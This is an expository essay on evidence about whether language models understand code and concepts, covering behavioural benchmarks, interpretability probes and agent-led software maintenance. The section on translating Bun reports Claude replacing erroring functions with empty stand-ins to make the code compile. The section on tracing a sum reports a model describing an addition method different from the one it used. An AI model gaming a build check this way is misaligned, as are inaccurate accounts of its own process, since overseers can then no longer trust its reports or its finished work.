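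An interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that labels every possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and *f*\* is the correct one. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that no human with a wrong interpretation would answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it agrees with *f*\* on the whole keystone but disagrees with it on some other example. For instance, a model might define "discount" perfectly and then classify a surcharge for customers under 65 as a discount for those customers.

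Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as rhyme schemes and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers asked it to produce examples, edit examples and judge whether given examples were valid. The models got 40% of the production and editing tasks wrong, and about 27.5% of the judgements. The paper reports the judgement error as 0.55 because it uses a scale on which guessing, which is wrong half the time, scores 1.

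In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that didn't follow it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme. It is hard to say that GPT-4o simply lacked the concept. To measure such inconsistency, the researchers had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether it was an example. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent in 32% of cases, while those of o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, were inconsistent in only about 1.5%.

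In a second test, models answered new questions related to ones they had got right, and then graded the answers. Here o3-mini did worse than GPT-4o, with about 33% of its grades wrong compared with 23%, so the two tests don't seem to measure a single tendency towards incoherence. The second test would also count a slip in calculation or grading as a conceptual failure.

One objection is that a definition isn't a good keystone even for people, since pupils often recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues responded by also requiring some correct judgements before crediting a model with passing the keystone, which improved later performance only modestly. However, they then counted a concept as understood only if the model answered all ten further questions correctly. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would manage this for only about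 60% of concepts.

Another objection is that people would fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. These examples are weaker evidence than a measured human error rate, which matters because the argument depends on what people can't get wrong. Some of the material also required expert judgement, such as identifying psychological biases in posts from an online forum. The experiment does show that a model's good definition of a concept is poor evidence that it will use the concept correctly. If the shop owner asked the model what a coupon is, she would learn little from a perfect answer about whether its code could return −20.

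### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question about a car wash spread on social media. The user wants to get their car washed 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many chatbots recommended walking, although the car has to be at the car wash. As with the coupon for 100 off, the right answer depends on a fact too obvious for anyone to mention.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the question to each model ten times through Opper, a company that provides access to models. Five models answered "drive" every time and 33 never did. Opper also had 10,000 people choose between the same two answers. Of these, 71.5% chose driving, so more than a quarter made the mistake too, though presumably many of them answered in a hurry.

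The wrong answers suggest that the models had the relevant knowledge. In Opper's published results, Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended walking because it would "allow you to easily transport your car to the wash". Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might need to go through the wash but still chose walking.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 a version of the question 20 times under each of six conditions. It never answered correctly when it got the question alone. Adding facts about the user's car and where it was parked raised its score to 30%, while instructions to set out the situation and the task before answering raised it to 85%. Stating the goal helped more than extra facts did, which again suggests that the model had knowledge it didn't use. However, in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6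 scored 100 out of 100 with these instructions alone, but between 0% and 30% when they were part of a long prompt from a real product.

Some people blamed the question's unclear wording, and others thought the chatbot should have asked why the user was going to the car wash. Chris Hay, a scientist quoted in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, replied that asking "would get annoying really quickly". The question also states the goal at the start, so vagueness is not a very good excuse.

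A correct answer can be misleading as well. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, point out that a model might say "drive" because driving seems the safer recommendation in general. They suggest also asking about someone who is going to the car wash to buy a gift card and can leave the car at home. They wrote 100 pairs of everyday questions in which a small edit, such as changing a couch to a lamp, removes a hidden requirement and reverses the better choice. Their measure of selectivity is

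*S* = *p*(A) − *p*(R),

where *p*(A) is how often a model makes the choice that the requirement calls for when it applies, and *p*(R) is how often it makes that choice after the edit has removed the requirement. A model that always chose driving would score 0. Their results for four of the ten models, using the versions available in July 2026, and for human raters were:

| | Requirement applies, *p*(A) | Requirement removed, *p*(R) | Selectivity, *S* |
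|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only questions on which the raters largely agreed. Still, all ten models applied absent requirements more often than they missed real ones. The main exception was the requirement that an object be at the destination, as in the car wash question. Averaged over the models, *p*(A) was 0.73 for these questions and at least 0.92 for every other kind. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on a car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

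The original question is no longer much use as a test. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist interviewed by IBM, says models have since learned the example from the internet. Claude Opus 4.8 gets it right in the single answer shown in Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, but the tyre question suggests models could learn the example without learning the general point.

Li and colleagues also varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models with publicly available weights preferred walking to driving. For a trip to a coffee shop, the preference for walking fell as the distance grew. It fell in much the same way for a trip to the car wash, but was lower by a roughly constant amount because the car had to be brought along. A system that had fully grasped this requirement would choose driving at every distance for that reason. These models seem to have treated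 it as one consideration among several, which is somewhere between lacking a concept and applying it properly.

The shop needs paired tests too. If a customer returns goods worth 100 and takes an item priced at 80 in exchange, the correct total is −20, because the shop owes her 20. A model that had learned never to let a total fall below 0 would handle the oversized coupon correctly but fail to give this customer her refund. Prompts that seem to fix such problems may only make a model more cautious in general. Li and colleagues tried three general instructions on four models, and only one of the 12 combinations improved selectivity by a statistically reliable amount, 0.04.

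Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, wrote 1,145 questions in which a plan can't work and irrelevant numbers can prompt a model to calculate. In one kind, the plan breaks an institution's rules, for instance by offering a photograph of banknotes as payment. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of 12 models, rejected the plan in 63.1% of questions of this kind and in 54.8% overall. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that had caused a model to fail.

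Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the problem but helped with the plan anyway in 13.5% of all the questions, and GLM-5.1 did so in 44.0%. Wu and colleagues asked about the underlying facts again without the misleading task, and models could often supply them. They conclude that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. This is probably right in many cases, but it only partly defends the claim that the models understand. On an ability-based account, understanding money includes noticing that a photograph of it won't pay for anything, even when the conversation is about something else.

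### When the owner hasn't said enough

For the first coupon, the model may do best to ask the owner which reduction comes first. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) reports earlier studies in which leading code models wrote code without asking in over 63% of ambiguous cases. When models did ask, the share of problems they solved at the first attempt rose by about 46 percentage points on average within five exchanges. So the models could use the answers well but had trouble telling which requests needed a question.

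*Can Code Language Models Learn Clarification-Seeking Behaviors?* (2025) distinguishes requests that are ambiguous, inconsistent or incomplete. "Apply the coupon and the senior discount" is ambiguous. A request would be inconsistent if it prohibited combining the two discounts but gave an example that combined them. It would be incomplete if it didn't mention coupons worth more than the item. To notice this omission, a model has to imagine customers using the coupons, not just read the request carefully.

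One way to detect ambiguity, which the survey credits to *ClarifyGPT* (2023), is to have the model write several solutions and check whether they behave the same way. If some versions charge the 70-year-old 56 and other versions charge 54, the model should ask. But the check misses any mistaken assumption that all the versions share, such as one that makes them all return −20 for the large coupon.

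*ClarifyCodeBench* (2026) tests six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, by making them either write code or ask one question at each turn. This makes the behaviour easy to score, but it leaves out working code with a note that it subtracts the coupon last, which many owners would prefer. The consequences of a wrong guess also matter. The two coupon rules differ by 2 on this sale, so an owner might rather correct the code than answer five questions about it.

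Failing to ask is weak evidence that a model lacks a concept, because the model might know that shops combine discounts in different ways and still write code at once because its training rewarded finished programs. The survey claims that human developers, unlike models, typically ask for more information. To test this comparison, researchers would have to give developers the same requests and the same freedom to guess.

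### Code that treats people differently

In late 2023, GPT-4 wrote a function called `assess_employability` that gave candidates between 30 and 50 a high probability of employment. *Bias Testing and Mitigation in LLM-based Code Generation* (2023) presents it as an example of unfair code. The function had no programming errors, but it was unfair because its inputs describe people applying for jobs, and their age is a bad reason to turn them down.

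*Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines this kind of bias with a formula. Let *n* stand for everything about a person except a protected attribute, such as age or sex, and let *p* and *p′* be two values of that attribute. A function *f* is biased if

*f*(*n*, *p*) ≠ *f*(*n*, *p′*).

By this formula alone, `final_price` is biased, because a 70-year-old non-member pays 64 and a 30-year-old non-member pays 80. The definition avoids this result by also requiring that the attribute shouldn't affect the outcome of the task. A computer can check the formula by changing one input, but judging what should affect the outcome requires knowledge of people and their institutions. The factory uses the same code to slow down its hotter machines, and nobody thinks that is unfair.

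*Bias Unveiled* (2024) measured how often models write such code. The researchers had four models write five functions for each task, 1,715 per model. Bias was most severe for age, gender and employment status, and GPT-3.5-turbo's bias score for age reached 31.25%. These models are now old, but *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that later studies with more realistic tasks also consistently found bias, including by ethnicity, age and gender.

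The earliest tasks were artificial. In one, models had to complete a function for identifying "disgusting people" from their ethnicity. No completion would be fair, so the task mainly tests whether a model will refuse or object. The employability task has a milder version of this problem because its prompt listed the candidate features that the function should use. If the list includes age, a function that ignores age looks unfinished, much as an answer that ignores the five small kiwis might. A model could know that age shouldn't decide who gets a job and still use it because the prompt seemed to require it.

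Human programmers might do the same, and many employers have preferred younger candidates. To compare programmers with models fairly, researchers could give programmers the same half-finished functions. If the programmers completed them in the same way, the models' results would still be a reason not to use the code, but they would be weaker evidence that models lack a concept that people have.

A paired test would also help here. The owner gives a model a customer record containing age, sex, nationality and years of membership. She asks for 20% off for customers over 65 in one version, and 10% off for loyal customers in the other. The customer's age should affect the price only in the first version, and sex and nationality should not affect it in either. A model that had only learned to avoid protected attributes would pass the second version, but in the first it would leave out the discount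 the owner asked for.

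## Evidence from inside the models

Two models could give the same answer to every question about `final_price` and still work differently, as LOOK-UP and EQUATION do. That difference matters in itself on a model-based account of understanding, and on an ability-based account it may still help predict how each model will handle untested cases. Models are also much easier to examine than brains, because researchers can record every number a model computes, change some of them and run it again.

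Researchers study a model's internal states, which are the vectors that each layer produces for each token. The hard part is establishing what, if anything, a given state represents.

### When an internal state represents something

Millière and Buckner describe two conditions for representation on which theories have largely converged. The information condition requires a state inside the system to reliably carry information about what it represents. The use condition requires that information to guide what the system does next, so that altering the state changes the system's behaviour in a way that fits what the state supposedly represents. Something can meet the first condition without meeting the second. For example, the wear on an old till's keys carries information about which prices are common in the shop, but the wear plays no part in adding up a bill.

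They also require that a representation can be wrong. If a state occurs whenever a customer is 65 or over, and occasionally when she is 64, its occurrence at 64 is a mistake only if the state has the function of tracking customers aged 65 or over. A model's states can acquire functions in training, as with the museum discounts.

### A hypothetical experiment on the discount rate

These conditions suggest an experiment on `final_price`, which is described here only as an illustration. Researchers give a model the function, a customer and a price, and record the vector **x** at the last token before the model answers. They then train a probe, a small separate classifier, to read from **x** which discount rate applies. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a score for each possible rate *r*,

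*s*ᵣ = **w**ᵣ · **x** + *b*ᵣ,

and picks the rate with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers in **w**ᵣ and *b*ᵣ on labelled examples, and the researchers then test the probe on new ones.

If customers over 65 always got 20% off in the examples, the probe could succeed by reading the customer's age. The researchers should therefore vary the function so that these customers sometimes get 10% or nothing. Millière and Buckner report that probes trained to distinguish true statements from false ones did worse than chance on the negations of the same statements, so the probes seem to have learned something other than truth.

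A successful probe would meet only the information condition. To test the use condition, the researchers take a case where the model correctly predicts 64 for a 70-year-old and a price of 80, and alter the state so that it encodes 10% instead of 20%. If the model uses this state as the discount rate, its prediction should move to 72. For a price of 50, the same change should move it from 40 to 45. A random change of the same size should not have this effect. If the prediction stays at 64, the model may not have used this information, or it may have had another copy elsewhere.

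The same tools could help explain a mistake. Suppose the model wrongly answers 72 for a 70-year-old member. If the probe reads 10%, and setting the state to 20% changes the answer to 64, the model had the wrong rate but calculated correctly with it. If the probe reads 20%, the mistake probably came later, in the multiplication. A behavioural test would record the same wrong answer in both cases.

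Even complete success would show only that the model represents a rate, because the factory's version of the code, which slows a hot machine by 20%, could give the same results.

### A model trained on small programs

Jin and Rinard (2023) ran something close to the first half of this experiment in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*. They trained a model on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language whose programs move a robot around a grid. Each program had six to ten instructions, such as `move` and `turnLeft`. Before each program, the training text showed five pairs of grids with the robot's world before and after the program ran, but never the grids in between. After training, the model wrote correct programs for 92.4% of 10,000 new sets of grids.

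Jin and Rinard then trained probes to predict, from the model's states as it wrote, which way the robot would be facing at that point in the program, how far it would be from its starting position, and whether an obstacle would be in front of it. The probes' combined accuracy ranged from 63.2% for a linear probe to 82.3% for the most complex one. In the second half of training, this accuracy rose closely with the share of the model's programs that were correct.

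However, the model's states might have contained only a copy of the starting grids and the instructions, and a probe trained on the right answers could have learned to run the programs itself. To test this, Jin and Rinard changed what the instructions meant. In one version they swapped left and right. In another they gave every instruction a new meaning, so that `turnRight`, for example, moved the robot forward. They worked out where the robot would go under the new meanings and trained new probes to read this from the same states. If the states held only a copy of the program, the new probes should have been as accurate as the original ones.

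| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small neural network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Larger neural network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every type of probe scored highest on the original meanings, so the model's states seem to reflect what the instructions do. But the largest probe still reached 76.1% on meanings the model had never encountered, so a high score from a powerful probe is weak evidence by itself. The conclusion depends on the differences between the columns, some of which are small.

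This result bears on Bender and Koller's claim that a learner could get meaning from tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret them. Jin and Rinard's model was trained only to predict the next token and had nothing added for interpreting tests. However, its examples were much tidier than the tests in real code, because they always came in the same format just before the program. The programs also had no branches, such as the `if` in `final_price`. Jin and Rinard never altered the model's own states, so they showed that the information was there without testing whether the model used it.

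Another experiment, which Millière and Buckner describe, did test whether a model uses the information in its internal states. Researchers trained a model to find the value of a variable in programs where one variable can take its value from another, as in `p = price` followed by `q = p`. By altering the model's states, they found that it had learned to store and fetch values regardless of the particular names or values. Earlier in training, it had relied on shallower shortcuts. Renaming `price` to `c` should have little effect on such a mechanism. But this model was trained specifically for the task, and a general-purpose model may not work the same way.

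### Othello and taxi rides

The best-known experiment of this kind, reviewed in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), used Othello-GPT, a small model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players place discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move flips any opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the player's own, so the contents of a square can change many times in a game. Researchers used probes to read the contents of the squares from the model's states, with an error rate as low as 1.7%. When they altered a state so that a black disc became white, the model chose moves that were legal only on the altered board. The model therefore met both the information condition and the use condition.

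At first only complex probes could read the board. Linear probes succeeded once researchers asked whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was, instead of whether it was black or white. A probe can therefore fail because researchers look for the wrong thing. In the discount experiment, the model might track the share of the price the customer pays, 0.80, without separately representing the 20% discount.

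But a model can meet both conditions and still lack a coherent picture of its subject. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that Othello-GPT works out the board with a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, argue that the usual tests are not strict enough to detect this, because they check only the next step. In the shop, two non-members aged 60 and 64 both pay full price today, so a model that confused them would still give the right price for each. The mistake would show only if someone asked what they will pay next year.

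Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. Their compression test checks whether a model treats two histories the same way if they lead to the same situation. A basket should have the same total whether a customer adds an item for 50 before or after one for 30, and anything she does next should have the same effect. Their distinction test checks whether the model distinguishes histories that lead to different situations.

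Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to models trained on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips, but it did badly on both tests. It also handled detours poorly. When they replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it rated least likely, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%, and with 10% replaced, it fell to 6%. Another model, trained on random walks through the streets, handled detours much better but still failed the compression test about half the time. The map they reconstructed from its routes contained impossible streets, and they concluded that the models were very far from recovering the real map.

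Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal states and reached a different conclusion. From these states, they could read the taxi's current position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They then altered the state to encode a different intersection, next to the destination. In 200 cases, the model chose the right move from the new position 93% of the time. It never chose that move without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they inserted a random intersection instead. They call the internal map highly faithful, although the evidence is somewhat weaker for streets than for intersections. In one test, inserting an intersection and a move activated the correct next intersection most strongly for 76.6% of streets.

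Beckmann and colleagues trace the illegal turns to how the model stores its map. It packs thousands of intersections into a space with far fewer dimensions, so their representations overlap. On long and unusual rides, the signal for the true position weakens and the model can mistake one intersection for another. Many of these mistakes are harmless because the model stores intersections with the same legal moves close together. Similarly, a model that mistook a 70-year-old for a 72-year-old would still charge the right price. When they kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

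Vafa and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the model had a good map and only made slips. They added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map reconstructed from these routes looked much more like Manhattan. But the model's own errors came from overlapping representations and clustered in difficult rides. Because they weren't random, this comparison doesn't rule out a good internal map. However, although Beckmann and colleagues improved the model's performance by supplying the correct position from outside, the model still got lost without that help and failed many detours even with it.

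The two studies had similar results for the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 12.7% of intersections from its states, and the model never succeeded in their detour test. So although it was excellent at its usual task, it had a poorer map than the random-walk model. The amount of training data may explain part of the difference, because the random-walk model learned from about 39 times as many tokens. But a third model, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, had almost as poor a map as the shortest-route model, even though it learned from more than a third as many tokens as the random-walk model.

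The Othello models show a similar contrast. Vafa and colleagues report that a model trained on random legal games passed their tests and coped with forced moves, while one trained on championship games failed at once. Most published code resembles championship games and shortest routes, since people write it for a purpose. That might be one reason models have trouble with programs that do odd things, though unfamiliar names and program length could have similar effects.

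### Tracing a sum

A model also has to do arithmetic to predict the shop's prices. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude 3.5 models adds 36 and 59. Beckmann and Queloz report that several pathways work in parallel. One estimates the sum at about 92, another computes its last digit, 5, and a third computes its last two digits, 95. Together they produce the answer, 95.

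When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it differs from the one they had traced. The model may have learned to explain addition from people's explanations and, separately, learned to add by predicting the results of sums.

If a model explains that a 70-year-old pays 64 because the age condition comes first and 80 × 0.80 is 64, it has shown that it can explain the function. The explanation is much weaker evidence of how it arrived at 64. Even if it used another method, that wouldn't mean it fails to understand addition or discounts. A person might know the school method and still work out 36 + 59 as 36 + 60 − 1.

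An explanation that a model writes before answering, such as "the 20% rate applies", becomes part of the text that the model uses to predict the price. Even so, Millière and Buckner report that the validity of such reasoning can be surprisingly unrelated to whether the answer is right. Researchers could test whether the answer depends on the reasoning by changing "20%" to "10%" in the explanation and seeing whether the answer changes to 72.

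### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected. They distinguish three levels of understanding in models, according to what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of the same thing. It depends on "features", which are directions in the space of a model's vectors that correspond to something in the input. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet became active when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in various languages and descriptions, and when the model received pictures of the bridge. It was most active for that bridge and weakly active or inactive for similar ones. When researchers set the feature's activity to ten times its normal maximum, the model's replies described the model itself as the bridge.

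For the shop, the most relevant features would be active in both prose and code. Beckmann and Queloz mention a feature for eyes that responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the eyes in typed faces such as ":)", and to code that draws eyes. A feature for discounts would have to respond to both "20% off for pensioners" and `price * 0.80` in the shop's code. It should be inactive for `speed * 0.80` in the factory's code, since otherwise it might be a feature for reductions in general. A harder test is whether it also stays inactive for the shop with a surcharge for younger customers, where people pay the same amounts but nobody gets a discount.

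Claude 3 Sonnet also had features for particular famous people, but features like these wouldn't be enough to represent the concept of a customer. Almost anyone can be a customer, and the same person stops being one when she goes home. A customer feature would have to activate for whoever is in that role, and altering it should affect what the model expects that person to be able to do, such as return the goods.

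Such results need cautious interpretation. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks each of a model's states down into parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Beckmann and Queloz note that the method's reliability is disputed, because some of what it finds may be a statistical artefact. It therefore matters whether altering a feature changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

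At the second level, which they call state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects concepts into facts. Some facts are fixed in training, for example that many shops give pensioners a discount. Others change while the model is working, like the contents of a square in Othello. With `final_price`, the model would have to track the current customer's age and membership, and update them when the next customer arrives. The altered state in the discount experiment would belong to this level.

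Principled understanding, the third level, connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is a small model trained to add numbers "modulo 113", where counting starts again from 0 after 112, as a clock starts again after 12, so 55 + 71 gives 126 − 113 = 13. At first the model got every sum in its training data right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

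Researchers worked out the method it had found. The model treats numbers as rotations around a circle, and gives each possible answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* a score that depends on

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113).

This value is largest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. But with *k* = 1, the next number up gets about 0.998, so the two are hard to tell apart. With *k* = 14, the next number up gets only about 0.71, but some wrong answers further away score almost as high as the right one. The model combines five values of *k*, so only the right answer scores high on all of them.

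During training, the model went from something like LOOK-UP to something like EQUATION. This happened only when the training penalised large weights (the model's adjustable numbers), which favoured a compact method over a long list of memorised sums. Getting the training examples right was not enough to cause the change.

For the discount function, the third level would require a mechanism that applies the first true condition, whatever the names, rates and prices. It should give 927.75 for a 25% discount on 1,237 as readily as 64 for a 20% discount on 80. Researchers have found some possible components in general-purpose models, including a mechanism in GPT-2 for comparing numbers, as `age >= 65` requires. A principle about discounts themselves would have to work differently. It might compare what a customer pays with the ordinary price, and so treat the shop with a discount differently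 from the shop with a surcharge.

### Sound and shallow mechanisms side by side

A model can have a mechanism at the third level and still answer mostly from memory or a crude association. Beckmann and Queloz call models a "motley mix" of mechanisms that work in parallel and vary greatly in quality. In one example, a model has a mechanism that correctly follows the logical form of an argument, but other mechanisms that respond to the plausibility of the statements can outweigh it. The model is then less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being institutions than a valid one about apples being fruits.

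Something similar could happen if `final_price` unusually charged customers aged 65 or over `price * 1.10`. For a price of 80, a mechanism that follows the code would push the answer towards 88, while an association between pensioners and discounts would push it below 80. In an ordinary shop, both would push it towards 64, so a correct answer wouldn't show which had contributed more. A mix of the two would also fit the moderate losses of accuracy that Le and colleagues found when they gave programs misleading names.

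Researchers can partly separate these mechanisms. Beckmann and Queloz describe a study in which researchers removed the model weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The model then became much worse at reciting memorised text and at answering factual questions without a source to consult, but largely kept its ability to reason logically. The same method could help show whether a model worked out `final_price` or adapted a stored copy. If the model could still write the function after losing most of its ability to recite, a stored copy would be a less likely explanation.

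People also mix good reasoning with shortcuts. Millière and Buckner point out that people more readily accept an invalid argument if they believe its conclusion, so using shortcuts doesn't by itself rule out understanding. Beckmann and Queloz agree, but they think people can notice when a shortcut is failing and override it with a principle, while models seem to have no central control that could do this reliably. They therefore consider it risky to trust a model as one would trust a person with the same record of correct answers.

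This contrast may be too strong for models that write out their reasoning and check it before answering. Someone could test this with the shop that charges pensioners more. If a model first answers 64, then corrects itself to 88 when asked to go through the code line by line, it has overridden the association, at least with prompting. Probing its states before and after the correction would help show whether it represented the right rate from the start or only on the second reading.

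## Evidence from models that maintain software and run shops

Most of the experiments so far gave a model one question or one short program at a time. A shop's discount function has to keep changing for as long as the shop does, and whoever maintains it needs to know why it is the way it is. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that this knowledge, not the code, is the main product of programming. He called it a "theory", a term he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory in this sense if she can do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

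According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can do three things:

1. Explain how the program relates to the world, including which activity each part of the code matches.
2. Justify why each part is the way it is.
3. Respond well when someone asks for a change.

One of Naur's examples is a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. A second group of programmers wanted to extend it, and the original group gave them the code, full documentation and personal advice. Several times, the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length. The original group noticed at once and suggested simpler changes. About ten years later, after other programmers had taken over without the original group's guidance, the compiler's structure was still visible, but their patches had made it useless. Naur says the second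 group was highly motivated, but a single case can't rule out that its members were less skilled.

### Adding a loyalty tier

Suppose the shop starts giving 25% off to anyone who has been a member for at least ten years. The obvious edit puts the new condition between the two existing ones:

```python
def final_price(customer, price):
    if customer.age >= 65:
        return price * 0.80
    elif customer.years_member >= 10:
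        return price * 0.75
    elif customer.is_member:
        return price * 0.90
    else:
        return price
```

On a price of 80, a 40-year-old who joined ten years ago now pays 60, but a 70-year-old who joined on the same day pays 64 because the code still checks age first. Whether this is a mistake depends on why the old version checked age first. The shop may have wanted age to take priority, or it may have wanted every customer to get the largest discount they qualified for. In the old function, each customer's price was the same under either rule, so nobody could have discovered the reason by running it.

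If the owner says that the largest discount should apply, there are still two ways to write the change. A programmer could move the ten-year condition to the top, or rewrite the function so that it collects all the customer's discounts and applies the largest. They give the same prices until the shop raises the senior discount to 30%:

| Version | 70-year-old, ten-year member | After the senior discount rises to 30% |
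|---|---|---|
| Age checked first | 64 | 56 |
| Ten years checked first | 60 | 60 |
| Largest discount applied | 60 | 56 |

The second version worked only because its conditions happened to be in order of size. Naur makes the same point about programs in general. A programmer can usually make a change in several ways that all produce the correct behaviour, but some fit the theory of the program and others are patches that cause trouble later.

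If a customer left the scheme for three years and then came back, someone has to decide whether those years count, and they can't work that out from the code. That decision also depends on the first of Naur's abilities. He thought that only someone who understands the world around the program can decide which parts of that world are relevant.

### Whether a model can have the theory

Naur's three abilities fit an ability-based account of understanding, and nothing in the list excludes a model. But he also believed that a theory is "inextricably bound to human beings". He argued that changing a program well requires noticing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. He thought nobody could reduce such similarities to rules, just as nobody could do so for the likeness between two faces. This argument is stronger against a program that follows explicit rules than against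 a neural network, which can learn to recognise faces without anyone writing down the criteria.

Dave (2025), in *Go read Peter Naur's "Programming as Theory Building" and then come back*, argues that models can't have theories because they learn from the products of other people's work. He quotes Ryle, who compared building a theory to a farmer making a path. The farmer has to dig and lay gravel before he can stroll along it. Strolling is like explaining a finished theory, and Ryle thought that philosophers often confuse it with the digging. Dave thinks a model that explains a program has never done the work of building a theory, so its apparent theory is an illusion.

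Dave's description of training leaves out the programs that models write in reinforcement learning. An agent that edits the shop's code, runs the tests and revises its edit is also doing some of the work, whatever it was trained on. Naur's warning about documents also applies to people. A newly hired programmer who has only the code and its documentation lacks the theory too, so the warning doesn't identify anything that models in particular can't do. Ryle explained having a theory largely by what a person is prepared to do, so someone who calls a model's theory an illusion should be able to say which of those things the model can't do.

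In *Programming (with AI agents) as theory building*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke argues that agents do build theories, because their logs show them forming hypotheses about a program, testing them and changing them. He sometimes races agents to find a bug, and sometimes they win. He thinks their problem is that they can't keep what they learn and have to start again in each session. Naur called a program "dead" once the team that held its theory had broken up, and thought it impossible to recover the theory from documentation alone. Goedecke finds this overstated, but says agents are always in roughly the position of someone trying to do so.

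How much of his agents' work he keeps gives some idea of how good the temporary theories are. He rejects about 80% of it after a quick look, reviews the rest carefully, and keeps about half of that, or 10% of the total. He usually rejects work because it doesn't fit his own theory of the system. These figures are one engineer's estimate, and he presumably expects to discard a lot, since he often runs several agents at once to explore a question.

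*Holding A Theory*, a blog post by the programmer codepoetics, offers a third view, that the theory was never only in people's heads because code, documents and working habits carry part of it. On this view, models lack a theory of the program but are unusually good at following the traces of one. The second group in Naur's story had all the information it needed but didn't know which parts mattered, and a model starting work on a large program has the same problem. In the shop example, if the earlier programmer had left a comment that each customer gets her largest discount and a test for a 70-year-old who has been a member for ten years, that would probably be enough for a model to add the loyalty tier correctly, and the programmer would deserve some of the credit.

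### Translating Bun

Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs. Its developers wrote it in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and it had recurring crashes and memory leaks. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust, a language that prevents many of these errors. At the peak, about 64 copies of the model worked at once, and the new version passed the whole test suite after 11 days in May 2026. Sumner puts the cost at around $165,000 and thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

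Sumner, who created Bun, isn't a neutral witness, because he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has used the new version of Bun since June. But Willison (2026), a programmer, examined his own copy of Claude Code and found convincing evidence that it uses the new version.

People contributed much of what made this possible. Sumner chose Rust and decided that the new code should follow the old code closely so that the team could still maintain it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks, which could test the new version unchanged because of the language it was written in. Sumner monitored the work for most of the 11 days and changed the instructions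 when something went wrong. For example, when he asked Claude to get all the parts to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. He also read much of the new code alongside the old before accepting it.

Translation tests knowledge of what a program does much more than knowledge of why it does it. The old version of Bun already defined how the new one should behave. Similarly, a model could translate the original `final_price` into Rust without knowing whether age takes priority or the largest discount applies. So the port is weak evidence that Claude had the kind of theory Naur described, which Bun's developers already had.

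Claude's code reviews are much better evidence about program semantics. After one copy of Claude had written a piece of code, at least two others reviewed it, with instructions to assume that it was wrong. One reviewer noticed that a library would keep using some memory after the new code had released it, and would then release it a second time. The code compiled and looked plausible, so to see the fault, the reviewer had to work out the order in which things would happen when the program ran.

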